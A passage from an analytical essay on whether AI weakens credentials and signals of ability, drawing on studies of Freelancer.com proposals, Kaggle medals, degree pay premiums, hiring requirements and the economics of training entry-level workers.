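where *X* is the work arriving from the stage before, *H* is human effort, and all three equal 1 before AI. If AI doubles *X* and people work as before, *Y* rises by 43 percent. If AI multiplies *X* by ten, *Y* rises by 59 percent, and even an unlimited supply of code would hardly raise it further. Similar losses at the next stage shrink the gain again.

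The model is a simplification, and the researchers fitted it to autocomplete, the oldest of the tools. Agents already do better than it predicts at the middle stages because they also take over some of the later work. The 30 percent figure therefore covers tools up to early 2026, and better ones may raise it. But even if AI handles reviewing and releasing an app, its user will still have to find people who want it.

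Experts' attention is scarce too. Self-taught programmers often try to make a name by improving open-source software, which anyone may use and offer changes to. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) compares 1,719 people who used AI agents to do this. Changes proposed by less experienced people drew 4.5 times as many review comments, took about five times as long to get a decision and had a 31 percent lower acceptance rate. This shows that someone more experienced still has to spend time on beginners' work before it is accepted. It doesn't show that agents made things worse for beginners, who had a harder time before AI as well.

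Even people whose software gets used may not become known for it. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that when an AI picks and installs free software for someone, that person has less reason to visit the project or interact with its creator. Many creators depend on that contact to be rewarded for their work. Most of the success in open source already goes to a few projects.

AI can also leave people with fewer contacts because they need less help. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research by Hoffmann and colleagues on 187,489 developers, some of whom got GitHub's coding assistant free because they ranked just high enough. Those developers spent more of their time on code and less on managing projects, and they worked with 79 percent fewer collaborators. Working alone is convenient for someone with an established reputation, but an outsider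 loses people who might have recommended them or started a company with them.

Money also remains a barrier, more so in some fields than in others. A software business can start with a laptop, but Conyngham had to pay a genomics centre before he could begin. Even the $20 a month that Segato mentions is a lot for some of the people AI might help most. The poorest twentieth of the Kenyan owners made about $15 a month or less in profit, and they could use GPT-4 only because the researchers paid for it.

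## Can employers still tell who is good?

An outsider who has become good at something still has to prove it to employers, and many used to do so with a careful application. Spence's model predicts that applications will stop proving ability once weak applicants can write them as easily as strong ones, which AI has nearly made possible.

### Proposals on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert tested this prediction on Freelancer.com, a website where people apply for small online jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs that employers posted between January 2021 and July 2024. An AI model scored the proposals, mainly on how well each one responded to the job. Proposals copied almost word for word from a worker's other applications got no credit for responding to the job.

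Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a $26 lower price did, when the average price was about $149. General polish made little difference. Galdin and Silbert think tailoring mattered because it showed effort. Applicants spent about a minute and a half on average reading the job post and writing the proposal, and those who spent longer were more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating.

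By spring 2024, the same improvement was worth about $15, and better-tailored proposals no longer predicted five-star work. The time applicants spent still predicted it, but employers can't see that time and could no longer reliably infer it from the proposals. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower on average. Jobs also drew an average of 63 applications, up from 29, and each application was less than half as likely to succeed as before.

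Cui, Dias and Ye (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025) studied eight months of data from the same website, around the launch of its AI tool in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 52 percent. It fell further among employers who had recently hired for similar work, perhaps because they noticed the change sooner. Most people who used the tool sent its draft with little or no editing. The same worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer editing, so employers could apparently still spot some signs of care.

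Employers also began to rely more on the worker's record on the site, which AI can't write. Galdin and Silbert found that employers valued a reputation score one standard deviation higher as much as a $28 lower price before ChatGPT, and as much as a $46 lower price afterwards. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between reputation and replies rose by 22 percent. They point out that this may favour established workers over newcomers. A self-taught programmer with no reviews may now find it harder to get a first job, although AI has made it easier to learn to program.

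### A market without written proof

Galdin and Silbert also used data from before ChatGPT to simulate what would happen if proposals lost all their value as a signal. They couldn't observe this directly because AI was changing the work itself at the same time.

Asking for more money lowers a worker's chance of getting the job, while spending longer on a proposal raises it but takes up the worker's time. Galdin and Silbert assumed that workers weighed these tradeoffs sensibly and that more able workers found it easier to write a good proposal. This let them infer each applicant's ability and cost of doing the job from the price the applicant asked and the time spent on the proposal. From employers' choices, they estimated that employers would pay about $52 more for a worker one standard deviation higher in ability.

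Then they reran the market with the same kinds of jobs and workers but no proposals. Workers could compete only on price. Employers had to judge each worker's ability by the average for people with a similar reputation and country who had applied about as quickly.

In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The average winning price fell by 5 percent, from $108 to $103. The effect also depended on how cheaply workers could afford to do the job:

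| | Fifth of workers with the lowest costs | Fifth of workers with the highest costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ablest fifth | Hired 15 percent less often | Hired 24 percent less often |
| Least able fifth | Hired 14 percent more often | Hired 39 percent more often |

Able people lose out partly because employers have little else to judge them by. Reputation, country and speed of applying explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. More able workers also tend to have slightly higher costs, so they do badly when employers choose mainly on price.

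Employers get weaker workers but pay them less, and on balance gain less than 1 percent. If that is right, they have little reason to pay for a better way to find able people, at least for jobs this small.

The simulation shows an extreme case and shouldn't be read as a forecast. Real proposals kept part of their value. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or pay in the five months after the AI tool arrived, though they warn that this may miss the long-term effect. Galdin and Silbert also infer ability partly from the time people put into their proposals, so a gifted programmer who writes applications quickly would count as weak.

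### Medals that depend on hidden answers

Kaggle runs data science contests and awards medals to the top finishers. Entrants build a model that makes predictions, and Kaggle scores the predictions against hidden answers. Entrants may use AI, but a polished write-up doesn't improve their score.

*Stranded Credentials* (Yao, 2026) examined 444,698 contest participations between 2018 and 2025. Before ChatGPT, people with one medal from the past year finished 10 to 12 percentile points higher than people without one. Recent medals kept most of this predictive power in the AI era. Medals more than a year old predicted very little before or after ChatGPT. The data contradicted Yao's recorded prediction that medals would go out of date faster once AI arrived.

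Kaggle used two kinds of contest. In an upload contest, entrants submit only their predictions, so Kaggle can't tell whether their method would work on new data. In a code contest, they submit the program and Kaggle runs it on data they haven't seen, which exposes methods that fail on new data.

Medals from upload contests lost 82 percent of their predictive power in the AI era, while medals from code contests gained some. AI is not the only likely cause, because Kaggle had begun replacing upload contests with code contests years before ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2024, upload contests fell from 26 a year to 3, while code contests rose from none to 24. People won few new upload medals, so the ones on their profiles grew old, and old medals predict little. Yao attributes about half of the loss to this ageing and a quarter to a fall in what upload medals of the same age could predict. His method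 can't explain the rest.

Like a degree, the titles Kaggle awards for contest medals, such as Grandmaster, last for life. In 26 percent of title-holders' contest entries in the AI era, every medal behind the title was more than a year old. Yao found that a summary giving more weight to recent medals predicted results about 13 percent better than the titles did, though the titles were better at picking out the very best. Most professions change more slowly than data science, so a degree probably takes longer to go out of date.

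These results are good news for outsiders, because nobody needs a degree to win a medal. But even Yao's improved summary explains only about 5 percent of the variation in how entrants do in a contest. He also has no data on employers, so he can't show that medals get people hired. And since entrants may use AI, medals predict how well people perform with it. An employer who needs to know what someone can do without AI would have to test that separately.

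### When AI ruins a signal

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) argue in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can make a signal, such as a job pitch, more or less informative depending on whom it helps most. Suppose that without AI, experts' pitches would score 70 on average and other people's would score 50. If AI adds 5 points for experts and 20 for everyone else, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, and employers can easily mistake a non-expert's lucky pitch for expertise. If AI adds 20 points for experts and 5 for everyone else, the gap grows to 35, and employers can spot experts more easily.

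AI can also blur a signal when it helps both groups equally on average, because some people get more out of it than others for reasons unrelated to expertise. In the model, the share of the differences in expertise that an employer can work out from a pitch is

*S* = (*V* + *C*)² / [*V* × (*V* + 2*C* + *B* + *N*)]

where *V* is how much expertise varies between people, *B* is how much the boost from AI varies, and *N* is how much luck varies. *C* is the covariance of expertise and boost, which is positive when experts gain more from AI than others and negative when they gain less. Without AI, *B* and *C* are zero.

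Cowgill and colleagues illustrate the model with *V* and *N* equal to 1 and *B* equal to 2. Before AI, the employer can identify half of the differences in expertise. With AI, that share falls to a quarter if the boost is unrelated to expertise (*C* = 0) and rises to two thirds if experts gain enough more than others that *C* is 1.

In a 2023 experiment, 343 people wrote pitches for a job or a startup, both in a field where they had experience and in one where they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing in those fields judged whether each writer had worked in the field. When writers could use ChatGPT, the judges' errors were 4 to 9 percent larger, and their demand for costlier evidence, such as a background check, was 6 to 9 percent higher. The judges became more accurate about writers from non-English-speaking countries,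 because ChatGPT helped the experienced writers from those countries more than the inexperienced ones.

These losses are small compared with the changes on Freelancer.com. But the judges knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, and real employers usually don't. Newer models may also help non-experts more.

In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) examine what happens to hiring when applicants' AI skills become very uneven. They assume that, among people with similar records, skill at polishing an application is unrelated to skill at the job. As polishing skill varies more and more, written materials become nearly useless under any hiring rule, and the best rule ends up choosing people by their qualifications and work history alone. An employer who keeps demanding polished materials can make applicants spend almost as much effort as the job is worth to them, without changing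 who gets it.

In Vaccari's model, employers need less written work from applicants when their supervised work trials are more demanding. Suppose passing for a strong applicant is worth 100 units of effort to a weak one, who would need 60 units to get through the trial. To put them off, employers also have to ask for written work that would take them another 40 units. AI reduces the effort that written work takes, so employers have to ask for more of it. But if the trial alone would take the weak applicant 100 units, employers don't need the written work.

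How companies charge for AI also matters in the same model. If a single company sells AI help for a flat fee, weaker applicants may be the only ones who find it worth buying, and everyone's written work can end up looking equally good. Freelancer.com did something similar by including its tool in memberships that started at $8.95 a month.

In the theoretical model, written work reveals ability again when several companies sell the same technology and compete on price. By 2024 several companies were selling AI that could write proposals, but on Freelancer.com better-tailored proposals still didn't predict better work. Real applicants may differ less in how well they edit AI drafts than applicants in the model do.

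Kaggle medals avoid most of these problems. AI can improve an entrant's predictions, but it can't change the hidden answers used to score them. Medals also go only to top finishers, so AI that helps everyone doesn't increase the number of winners. University grades usually have no such limit, so if AI improves everyone's essays, everyone can get a higher grade.

### What this means for degrees

Most degrees combine supervised exams with coursework that students could use AI to write. The House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026) reports a 2026 survey in which 94 percent of UK university students said they had used AI to help with assessed work, but only 12 percent said they had used its text directly. The 94 percent includes harmless uses, such as asking for an explanation, so it doesn't measure cheating. The 12 percent may be too low, because some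 students won't admit to using AI text.

Suppose that, without AI, a strong student would score 75 on any piece of work and a weak student would score 55. Suppose also that AI raises the weak student's coursework mark to 72 but doesn't improve the strong student's. If the degree depends only on coursework, the gap between them shrinks from 20 marks to 3. If exams count for half, it shrinks to 11.5, and if only exams count, it stays at 20. It could grow if the weak student relied on AI so much that they learned less, as happened to the Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot.

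Supervised exams can therefore restore much of a degree's value as a signal. The House of Lords Library says that some universities are returning to handwritten and oral exams. Many others combine open-book assessments that allow AI with assessments that ban it, though they find the bans hard to enforce. The Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, has been studying AI's effect on assessment and said in October 2026 that it would publish its main findings shortly.

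A 2026 MIT committee, cited in Yao's study of competitive programmers, suggests letting students use AI freely on assignments in courses where the main assessment bans it. Students could then use AI to learn, and those who had used it to avoid learning would do badly on that assessment.

Exams have drawbacks too. A three-hour exam can't show whether a student could sustain a year-long project, and it measures unaided skill, though most graduates will work with AI. An oral exam on a long project would show employers more of what they need to know. The student could use AI to produce the project but would have to explain and defend it alone. Universities would have to pay for the examiners' time, and that cost is one reason they set so many essays.

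Supervised assessment helps graduates only if employers know about it. An employer who sees only the grade on a CV may not know how much of it came from supervised work, so universities could list exam and coursework marks separately.

### Degrees, track records or tests?

If employers trust applications less, they might fall back on degrees and famous universities. They might also move to tests, trial work and public portfolios, which would help talented people without degrees.

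So far there is more evidence that employers are relying on track records than on degrees. The reputation scores on Freelancer.com summarise past jobs and reviews, so they can't show whether employers elsewhere now care more about where someone studied. According to the House of Lords Library, the share of UK employers who call degrees important rose only from 18 percent in 2022 to 20 percent in 2024. The exams regulator Ofqual also found very little change in its surveys. Most of these surveys predate the strongest AI models, and degree requirements in job adverts are a better guide than surveys to what employers do.

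The evidence for tests is weaker. The judges in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment wanted more costly checks, but they were in a study, and a real employer would have to pay for such checks. Yao cites two 2026 studies in which scores on unsupervised tests rose when people could use AI, so these tests aren't much of a solution. AI may make interviews cheaper. *Better Together* (2025) suggests that reports from AI-led interviews may be especially useful for junior technical jobs, where employers learn little from CVs. An employer could then interview hundreds of applicants, but this would only work if the applicants weren't getting their answers from another AI.

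Some recruiters still reward claims that anyone could make. In the hiring experiment in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), recruiters favoured software engineers who claimed AI skills on their CVs without evidence. The predicted chance of an interview was about 60 percent for these applicants and 71 percent for those with a LinkedIn certificate, where 50 percent would mean recruiters had no preference. AI skills also partly made up for lacking a bachelor's degree. This helps outsiders for now, but if the theory is right, the advantage will fade as more people make the same claim.

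Public portfolios vary as much as degrees in how well they show ability. A working app used to be decent evidence that its maker could program, but now it may only show that they can describe an app to an AI. Contest results and open-source contributions accepted by a project's maintainers are better evidence because someone else checked the work. Many occupations, such as management or teaching, have no equivalent of either.

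Employers can also use track records to decide whom to test. Suppose a job draws 63 applicants, the recent average on Freelancer.com, and the employer has time to supervise five trials. If the five people with the best records get the trials, a brilliant applicant without a record won't get one. Qian and Yu describe a 2026 model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which a firm gives more weight to experience as written applications become less informative, and may turn away inexperienced people who would have been good. A fairly cheap test between the application and the full evaluation can give some of them another chance.

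Qian and Yu propose a solution that needs no extra test. Employers would hire people with strong records without asking for written materials, and would let some of the others compete by submitting materials that meet a very high standard. If the standard is high enough, weak applicants can't reach it even with the best AI skills, but a few strong ones can. This works better than hiring on records alone, but it would help few outsiders because they would need to be good at both the job and polishing applications. The share of jobs filled this way also shrinks towards zero as polishing skill becomes more uneven.

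## Have degrees lost value in pay and hiring?

If AI is making degrees worth less, graduates' advantage over other people in pay or in finding work should be shrinking. In the United States, both advantages have shrunk slightly since 2024. People with doctorates and professional degrees still earn the most and are the least likely to be unemployed.

### Pay and unemployment by degree

The pay figures below come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publication *Median weekly earnings of full-time wage and salary workers* and cover people aged 25 and over. The 2024 unemployment rates come from BLS's *Education pays* (2025). The 2025 rates come from DegreeCalc's *Salary by Degree Level*, a commercial web page for students that copies them from BLS. BLS gets its figures from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Professional degrees include those in medicine, law, dentistry and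 pharmacy.

| Highest qualification | Weekly pay, 2024 | Weekly pay, 2025 | Unemployment, 2024 | Unemployment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | $2,278 | $2,307 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Professional degree | $2,363 | $2,294 | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Master's degree | $1,840 | $1,876 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Bachelor's degree | $1,543 | $1,578 | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| High school diploma | $930 | $966 | 4.2% | 4.3% |
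| No high school diploma | $738 | $770 | 6.2% | 6.1% |

In 2025, people with doctorates earned 46 percent more than people with only a bachelor's degree and about 2.4 times as much as high school graduates. But doctorate holders' pay rose more slowly, by 1.3 percent from 2024, compared with 2.3 percent for people with bachelor's degrees and 3.9 percent for high school graduates. Pay for people with professional degrees fell by 2.9 percent.

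BLS's *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) gives the newest official pay figures, which cover the third quarter of 2026, and puts all advanced degrees in one group. High school graduates earned $993 a week, people with only a bachelor's degree $1,602, and people with an advanced degree $1,932. Those with only a bachelor's degree earned 61 percent more than high school graduates, down from 63 percent in 2025 and 66 percent in 2024. Those with an advanced degree earned 95 percent more than high school graduates, down from 99 percent in 2025 and 104 percent in 2024.

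The weekly pay gap between workers with bachelor's degrees and those with high school diplomas hardly changed in dollars, at $613, $612 and $609. But prices rose 3.5 percent in the year to the third quarter, so the gap shrank after inflation. High school graduates' pay also rose more slowly than prices.

These changes are small, and a single quarter isn't strictly comparable with a yearly average. The 2025 averages also leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey. AI may not be the cause of a shrinking premium, since the college premium had stopped rising years before ChatGPT, as economists including Autor had reported by 2020.

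The sharp fall in median pay for people with professional degrees is probably weak evidence about doctors' pay. BLS counted 1.72 million full-time workers with these degrees in 2024 and 2.00 million in 2025. Medical, law, dental and pharmacy schools produce far fewer than 280,000 graduates a year, so the survey probably reached a different mix of people. A median can fall because more low earners enter the group, even if nobody takes a pay cut.

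Unemployment rose for every group with a degree and barely changed for everyone else. Among people with doctorates it rose by half, but more than 98 percent of those who wanted work still had a job. The rate for those aged 25 to 64 was back at 1.2 percent in October 2026, after 1.9 percent in June and 1.0 percent in July, according to FRED's *Unemployment Rate*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes from BLS. The survey reaches about one American household in 2,200, so the monthly rate depends on perhaps two dozen unemployed people with doctorates, and a few more or fewer can change it substantially. The rate for people with professional degrees, also on FRED, fell from 2.7 percent in December 2025 to 1.0 percent in March 2026.

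The unemployment rate for bachelor's degree holders is steadier because there are far more of them. It rose from 2.8 percent in April 2026 to 3.1 percent in August, according to FRED. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Americans with at least a bachelor's degree made up a quarter of the unemployed in September 2025, the highest share in records going back to 1992. This is partly because there are more graduates than before. Graduates made up 47 percent of full-time workers aged 25 and over in 2025, so they were still less likely than others to be out of work.

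College graduates are still less likely to be unemployed than people without a high school diploma, but the gap has narrowed over two decades. Fortune (2026) reports that unemployment fell from 6.9 percent in 2006 to 6.4 percent in early 2026 among people without a diploma, and rose from 2.2 percent to about 2.8 percent among college graduates. People without a diploma were about 3.1 times as likely as college graduates to be unemployed in 2006 and 2.3 times as likely in early 2026.

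These figures all cover everyone with a degree, most of whom earned it long before ChatGPT. Pay for people finishing a doctorate this year could fall a good deal before the median for all 3.4 million full-time workers with doctorates changed noticeably.

### Pay inside the most exposed occupations

National medians also mix people in very different jobs, so they can't show whether AI is responsible for a change. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, whose model of cheaper schooling appeared in the first section, test it on pay reports from the same government survey between January 2018 and June 2026. They rank occupations by a 2021 index of how much the abilities a job requires overlap with what AI can do. The top quarter includes software developers, accountants, financial managers and lawyers. The bottom quarter includes truck drivers, waiters and construction labourers. They compare only these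 two groups, which together have about 316,000 pay reports.

For each group, they estimate how much an extra year of schooling adds to pay among people in the same occupation, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the exposed occupations, a year added 7.48 log points before and 6.94 after. (A log point is close to one percent when the difference is small.) In the least exposed occupations, it added 1.70 before and 1.71 after. They use the change in the least exposed occupations to estimate what would have happened anyway. Subtracting it leaves a fall of 0.55 log points in the exposed occupations, about 7 percent of what a year of schooling added there before. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 to one of about 0.9.

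The model predicts a fall like this because, when AI supplies knowledge, a colleague's additional schooling makes up a smaller share of the knowledge both workers can use.

Before ChatGPT, a worker with four more years of schooling than a colleague earned about 35 percent more (4 × 7.48 = 29.9 log points, and e^0.299 ≈ 1.35). Afterwards, the premium was about 32 percent (4 × 6.94 = 27.8 log points, and e^0.278 ≈ 1.32). If the less-schooled colleague makes $60,000, the better-schooled one would have made about $80,900 before and about $79,200 after.

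A loss of $1,700 a year is small next to a premium of over $19,000, and would hardly matter to someone deciding whether to study. If the return to schooling fell by the same amount every three and a half years, it would take about half a century to reach zero. Tarifi's claim that students risk wasting years would hold only if the return had fallen far more than this, or were to fall much faster in the future.

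In exposed occupations, another year of experience now raises pay more than it used to early in a career, and less late in one. The gain from the next year has risen by 0.26 log points for people with three years' experience and fallen by 0.12 log points for people with 25 years. The change is close to zero at 15 years and turns negative at about 18. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that judgment gained through practice is worth more when codified knowledge is abundant, and that people learn such judgment fastest early on. Late in a career, some of what people know belongs to older ways of working that AI has made less useful.

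The 18-year mark is where an extra year of experience stops adding more to pay than it did before, not where workers start to lose money. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe the change as favouring less experienced workers, which can mislead because a steeper rise in pay during the first years helps people who already have a few years of experience and leaves beginners further behind.

By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, workers in exposed occupations with 16 years of schooling (the length of a bachelor's degree) and 15 years' experience earn about 3 percent less than they otherwise would have. New graduates earn nearly 6 percent less. The estimate for new graduates is less reliable because people with no experience are at the edge of the data. It fits other evidence that young workers have lost jobs in these occupations, but those losses could also distort it, since the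 young people who kept their jobs may be unusually good.

The rise in the return to early experience counts slightly against Autor's view that AI is good at acquiring tacit knowledge. If AI supplied the judgment that people pick up in their first years of work, those years should raise pay by less than before. But the result depends on the measure of AI exposure. With an index of how much time a language model saves on an occupation's tasks, the return to schooling still fell by 0.42 log points, while the rise in the return to early experience shrank from 0.26 to 0.06, which could easily be chance.

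### Did AI cause the fall?

Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested their result in several ways. First, they treated January 2020 as ChatGPT's release date and used only data from before 2022. This placebo test should have found a change if the pandemic had affected office jobs differently. It found none (the estimated effect on the return to schooling was −0.02 log points). In the four years before ChatGPT's actual release, the return to schooling had followed the same trend in both groups of occupations.

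They also let each occupation start with its own return to schooling and to experience, and the fall was then 0.58. When they excluded computer and mathematical jobs, in case layoffs at technology companies explained the result, the fall was 0.49.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also compared the second-lowest quarter of occupations by AI exposure with the lowest, and this test went less well. AI should matter little to either, yet the return to schooling fell by 0.49 log points in the second-lowest quarter, almost as much as in the most exposed jobs. They point out that this gap was already narrowing before ChatGPT, and that the return to experience didn't change shape there as it did in the exposed occupations. That is a fair answer, but the test still shows that something other than AI can lower the return to schooling by about as much.

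If AI caused the fall, occupations more exposed to it should also have lost more. Compared with the least exposed fifth of occupations, schooling lost 0.47, 0.48, 0.30 and 0.61 log points in the other four fifths, in order of increasing exposure. The most exposed fifth lost the most, as expected, but the second most exposed lost the least of the four. Total pay for college-educated workers fits better, with losses that grow steadily with exposure from 0.9 percent to 3.0 percent.

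The timing is also odd for an effect of AI, which should have been small at first and grown as more people used better models. Compared with the year before ChatGPT's release, the return to schooling was 0.91 log points lower in the first year after it, 0.35 lower in the second, 0.12 lower in the third and 1.01 lower in the fourth, for which the data run only to June 2026. One of the two big drops had therefore happened by the end of 2023, when few firms can have reorganised work around ChatGPT. Each yearly figure has a wide margin of error, so the pattern may be noise, and the researchers draw no conclusions from it. But because the yearly figures are so uneven, the average fall of 0.55 log points can't be projected forward as a trend.

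The hardest problem is that the survey hides high earnings to protect privacy. Until March 2023, it recorded any pay above $2,884.61 a week, or $150,000 a year, as exactly that amount. In April 2023, it began recording the average pay of the top 3 percent of earners instead. This affects 11.5 percent of workers in exposed occupations and 19 percent of those with postgraduate degrees, compared with 0.7 percent of workers in the least exposed occupations.

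Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat each hidden wage as "at least the limit" and estimate the rest by assuming that pay follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. When they instead treated the recorded averages as people's real pay, the fall in the return to schooling shrank to 0.09 log points, indistinguishable from zero. They argue that this check is too harsh because it gives every top earner in a given month the same pay, whatever their education. They then applied a single limit to all years, so that the change of rule couldn't affect the result. The estimated fall was 0.53 log points, or 0.40 and 0.45 with lower limits.

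This is a good answer to the worry that the new rule created the result, but the size of the fall still depends partly on assumptions about pay that nobody outside the survey can see. A working paper by Absawy (2026), which Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite, also combines this survey with a measure of AI exposure and finds that the education premium rose. Absawy treats hidden earnings differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. On balance, the return to schooling in exposed occupations probably fell a little after 2022, but it is less certain that AI caused this.

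### Cheaper knowledge or a weaker signal?

Even if AI caused the fall in the pay premium for schooling, pay data can't easily show how. The premium would fall whether employers trusted degrees less as proof of ability or AI made knowledge easier to acquire. Levy Yeyati and colleagues concede that a technology that helps firms find out faster how good people are could shrink the premium without any change in what schooling teaches.

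AI making degrees easier to get can be mostly ruled out as the cause of a fall across the whole group. If AI in coursework has weakened degrees as a signal, this should affect people who graduated after 2022. Workers in the exposed occupations left education about 20 years ago on average, so recent graduates are too few to account for the fall.

Employers could still have found other ways to judge experienced staff, such as AI tools that track their work. Comparing workers by how long they have been with their employer would help to separate the explanations. A firm that has employed someone for ten years already knows how good they are, so a weaker signal from their degree should hardly affect their pay. If knowledge has become easier to get, the degree premium should fall for new and long-serving staff alike. The study measures experience only roughly, as years since leaving school, and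 estimates one change in the return to schooling for workers of all ages.

### What this says about PhDs and medical degrees

The study measures years of schooling, so it applies only indirectly to PhDs and medical degrees. It also compares people within the same occupation, so it leaves out much of a degree's value, which lies in getting into the occupation. Before ChatGPT's release, workers in the exposed occupations earned nearly twice as much an hour as those in the least exposed ones, and 71 percent of the former had a college degree, compared with 9 percent of the latter. An accountant whose degree now earns a slightly smaller premium over other accountants still earns far more than a truck driver.

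The limits of this method are clearest in medicine. Every physician has a medical degree, so comparing physicians with more and less schooling can't show what the degree is worth. The survey also used to stop recording exact pay above $150,000, far below the median for physicians and surgeons, which DegreeCalc reports from BLS as $275,930 a year in May 2025. If AI had cut most doctors' pay by a fifth, the results would barely have changed.

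The study counts a PhD's years of supervised practice as schooling. If practice early in a career has become more valuable, as the study suggests, a PhD could be losing value as schooling and gaining it as experience, and the two effects can't be separated in the data. The study also treats a year of engineering and a year of literature as the same, although pay varies widely between fields. Petroleum engineers, who typically have a bachelor's degree, have median pay of $144,910 a year according to DegreeCalc, while the median for people with doctorates is about $120,000.

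A degree also raises earnings partly through the work experience that follows it. The economist David Deming found that the American college premium grows from 27 percent at age 25 to 60 percent at age 55, mainly because graduates move into professional jobs where pay rises faster with time. The return on a long degree chosen now therefore depends mostly on what those jobs will pay in the 2040s and 2050s. The official figures and a study that ends in June 2026 are weak evidence of pay that far ahead.

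### Do employers still ask for degrees?

Pay reacts slowly because firms rarely cut the wages of people they already employ, but employers can change their hiring requirements much sooner. British employers don't seem to have done so. The share who called degrees important was 18 percent in 2022 and 20 percent in 2024, and these figures are low partly because many small firms seldom need graduates. Students hadn't turned away from degrees either. The House of Lords Library reports that UK universities had only 0.25 percent fewer applicants in 2025 than at their 2022 peak, although the size of each age group and the pandemic also affect that number.

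Surveys and job adverts show what employers say they think and want. Many American companies and state governments have announced that they are dropping degree requirements and hiring for skills. If they are doing so, self-taught people should be getting jobs that used to be closed to them.

The best-known study of whether dropping degree requirements changes who gets hired is a February 2024 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and Harvard Business School. The number of roles from which employers dropped a degree requirement each year rose almost fourfold between 2014 and 2023. In those roles, the share of new hires without a degree then rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Because only some jobs had dropped the requirement, the change affected fewer than one in 700 hires in 2023.

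About 45 percent of the companies changed their adverts but not whom they hired. Another 18 percent hired more people without degrees for a while, then returned to their earlier hiring practices. The remaining 37 percent made a lasting change to their hiring.

Deleting a degree requirement from a job advert costs nothing, but it doesn't change the rest of the hiring process. A manager with 60 applications still sees who went to university and may still use that to decide whom to interview. If written applications have become less informative, as they did on Freelancer.com, the manager has more reason to do so. To give applicants without degrees a real chance, a company also has to add a way for them to show their ability, such as a supervised test or a trial project, and that costs money.

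Most employers had barely begun to use AI by 2023, so the Burning Glass and Harvard report can't show whether AI is speeding up the change. It does give a reason to distrust claims based on job adverts alone, such as one from the consultancy PwC. PwC concluded that employers in the occupations most exposed to AI had started to ask entry-level applicants for skills once expected of senior staff, such as leadership and strategic thinking. But PwC sells advice on adopting AI, and an employer who asks for strategic thinking may well hire someone without it. If the adverts do reflect whom firms hire, the new requirements don't help self-taught beginners, who are especially unlikely to have led a team.

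## Are the entry-level jobs where professionals learn disappearing?

Most professionals learn much of their work in their first job, where senior colleagues give them simple tasks and correct the results. Firms have been willing to pay for this training because beginners did useful work while they learned, but AI can now do many of the same tasks.

### Why firms train beginners

Suppose a trainee's routine work is worth 60 a year to a firm. The firm pays her 45, and a senior colleague's time teaching her costs another 15. The firm breaks even and ends up with an experienced employee.

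If AI does half of that routine work, she adds only 30, and the firm loses 30 a year. It could cut her pay to 15, but few people can live on that, and the law may forbid it. It could charge her 30 a year for the training, which would shut out anyone without savings. It could also look for a subsidy or stop hiring trainees.

The firm could also treat the loss as an investment. It would lose 90 over three years. To recover that over the next three, it would have to pay her 30 a year less than her work was worth by then. But as Becker pointed out, a rival that had spent nothing on training could offer her the full amount. The economist Luis Garicano describes the usual solution in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, so it recovers the cost of training before the associate can leave.

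A trainee's value to a firm depends on how much she adds to what AI would produce alone, because the firm can use AI without her. This is true even though using AI may make her far more productive.

| | Trainee produces | AI alone produces | Trainee adds | Firm's result after 60 in costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| AI mainly helps the trainee | 100 | 30 | 70 | Gains 10 |
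| AI can do most of the work | 100 | 70 | 30 | Loses 30 |

With AI, the trainee produces 100 in either case. If AI alone would produce 30, the firm has a reason to train more people. If AI alone would produce 70, the firm loses money on her, although she is just as productive. So the large gains that new call-centre agents got from an AI assistant don't show that call centres will want more new agents. The table leaves out the extra work for juniors that cheaper services might create by attracting more customers.

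*Will AI Replace Juniors?*, a survey experiment from November 2026, described entry-level work to some managers as standardised and clearly structured, and to others as needing judgment, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. Those who read the second description were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. These are stated intentions, and managers may act differently when they have a budget to meet.

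### Where the next experts would learn

Suppose a profession has 100 senior members, 5 of whom retire each year, and half of all trainees become senior after five years. The profession then needs 10 new trainees a year. If firms start hiring only 6, the number of seniors stays the same for five years, because earlier trainees are still coming through. After that, only 3 people a year replace the 5 who retire. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, since each hopes to hire seniors whom others have trained. This may not matter if AI has by then reduced the need for seniors, but firms have to decide how many people to train years before they find out.

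Training can also get worse even if the number of jobs doesn't fall. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices learn by working beside experts and later reach their mentor's level of skill. Novices have no savings, and they can't borrow against their future pay because a lender can't repossess what they have learned. All they can offer a good expert in exchange for training is routine work, and AI makes that work less valuable.

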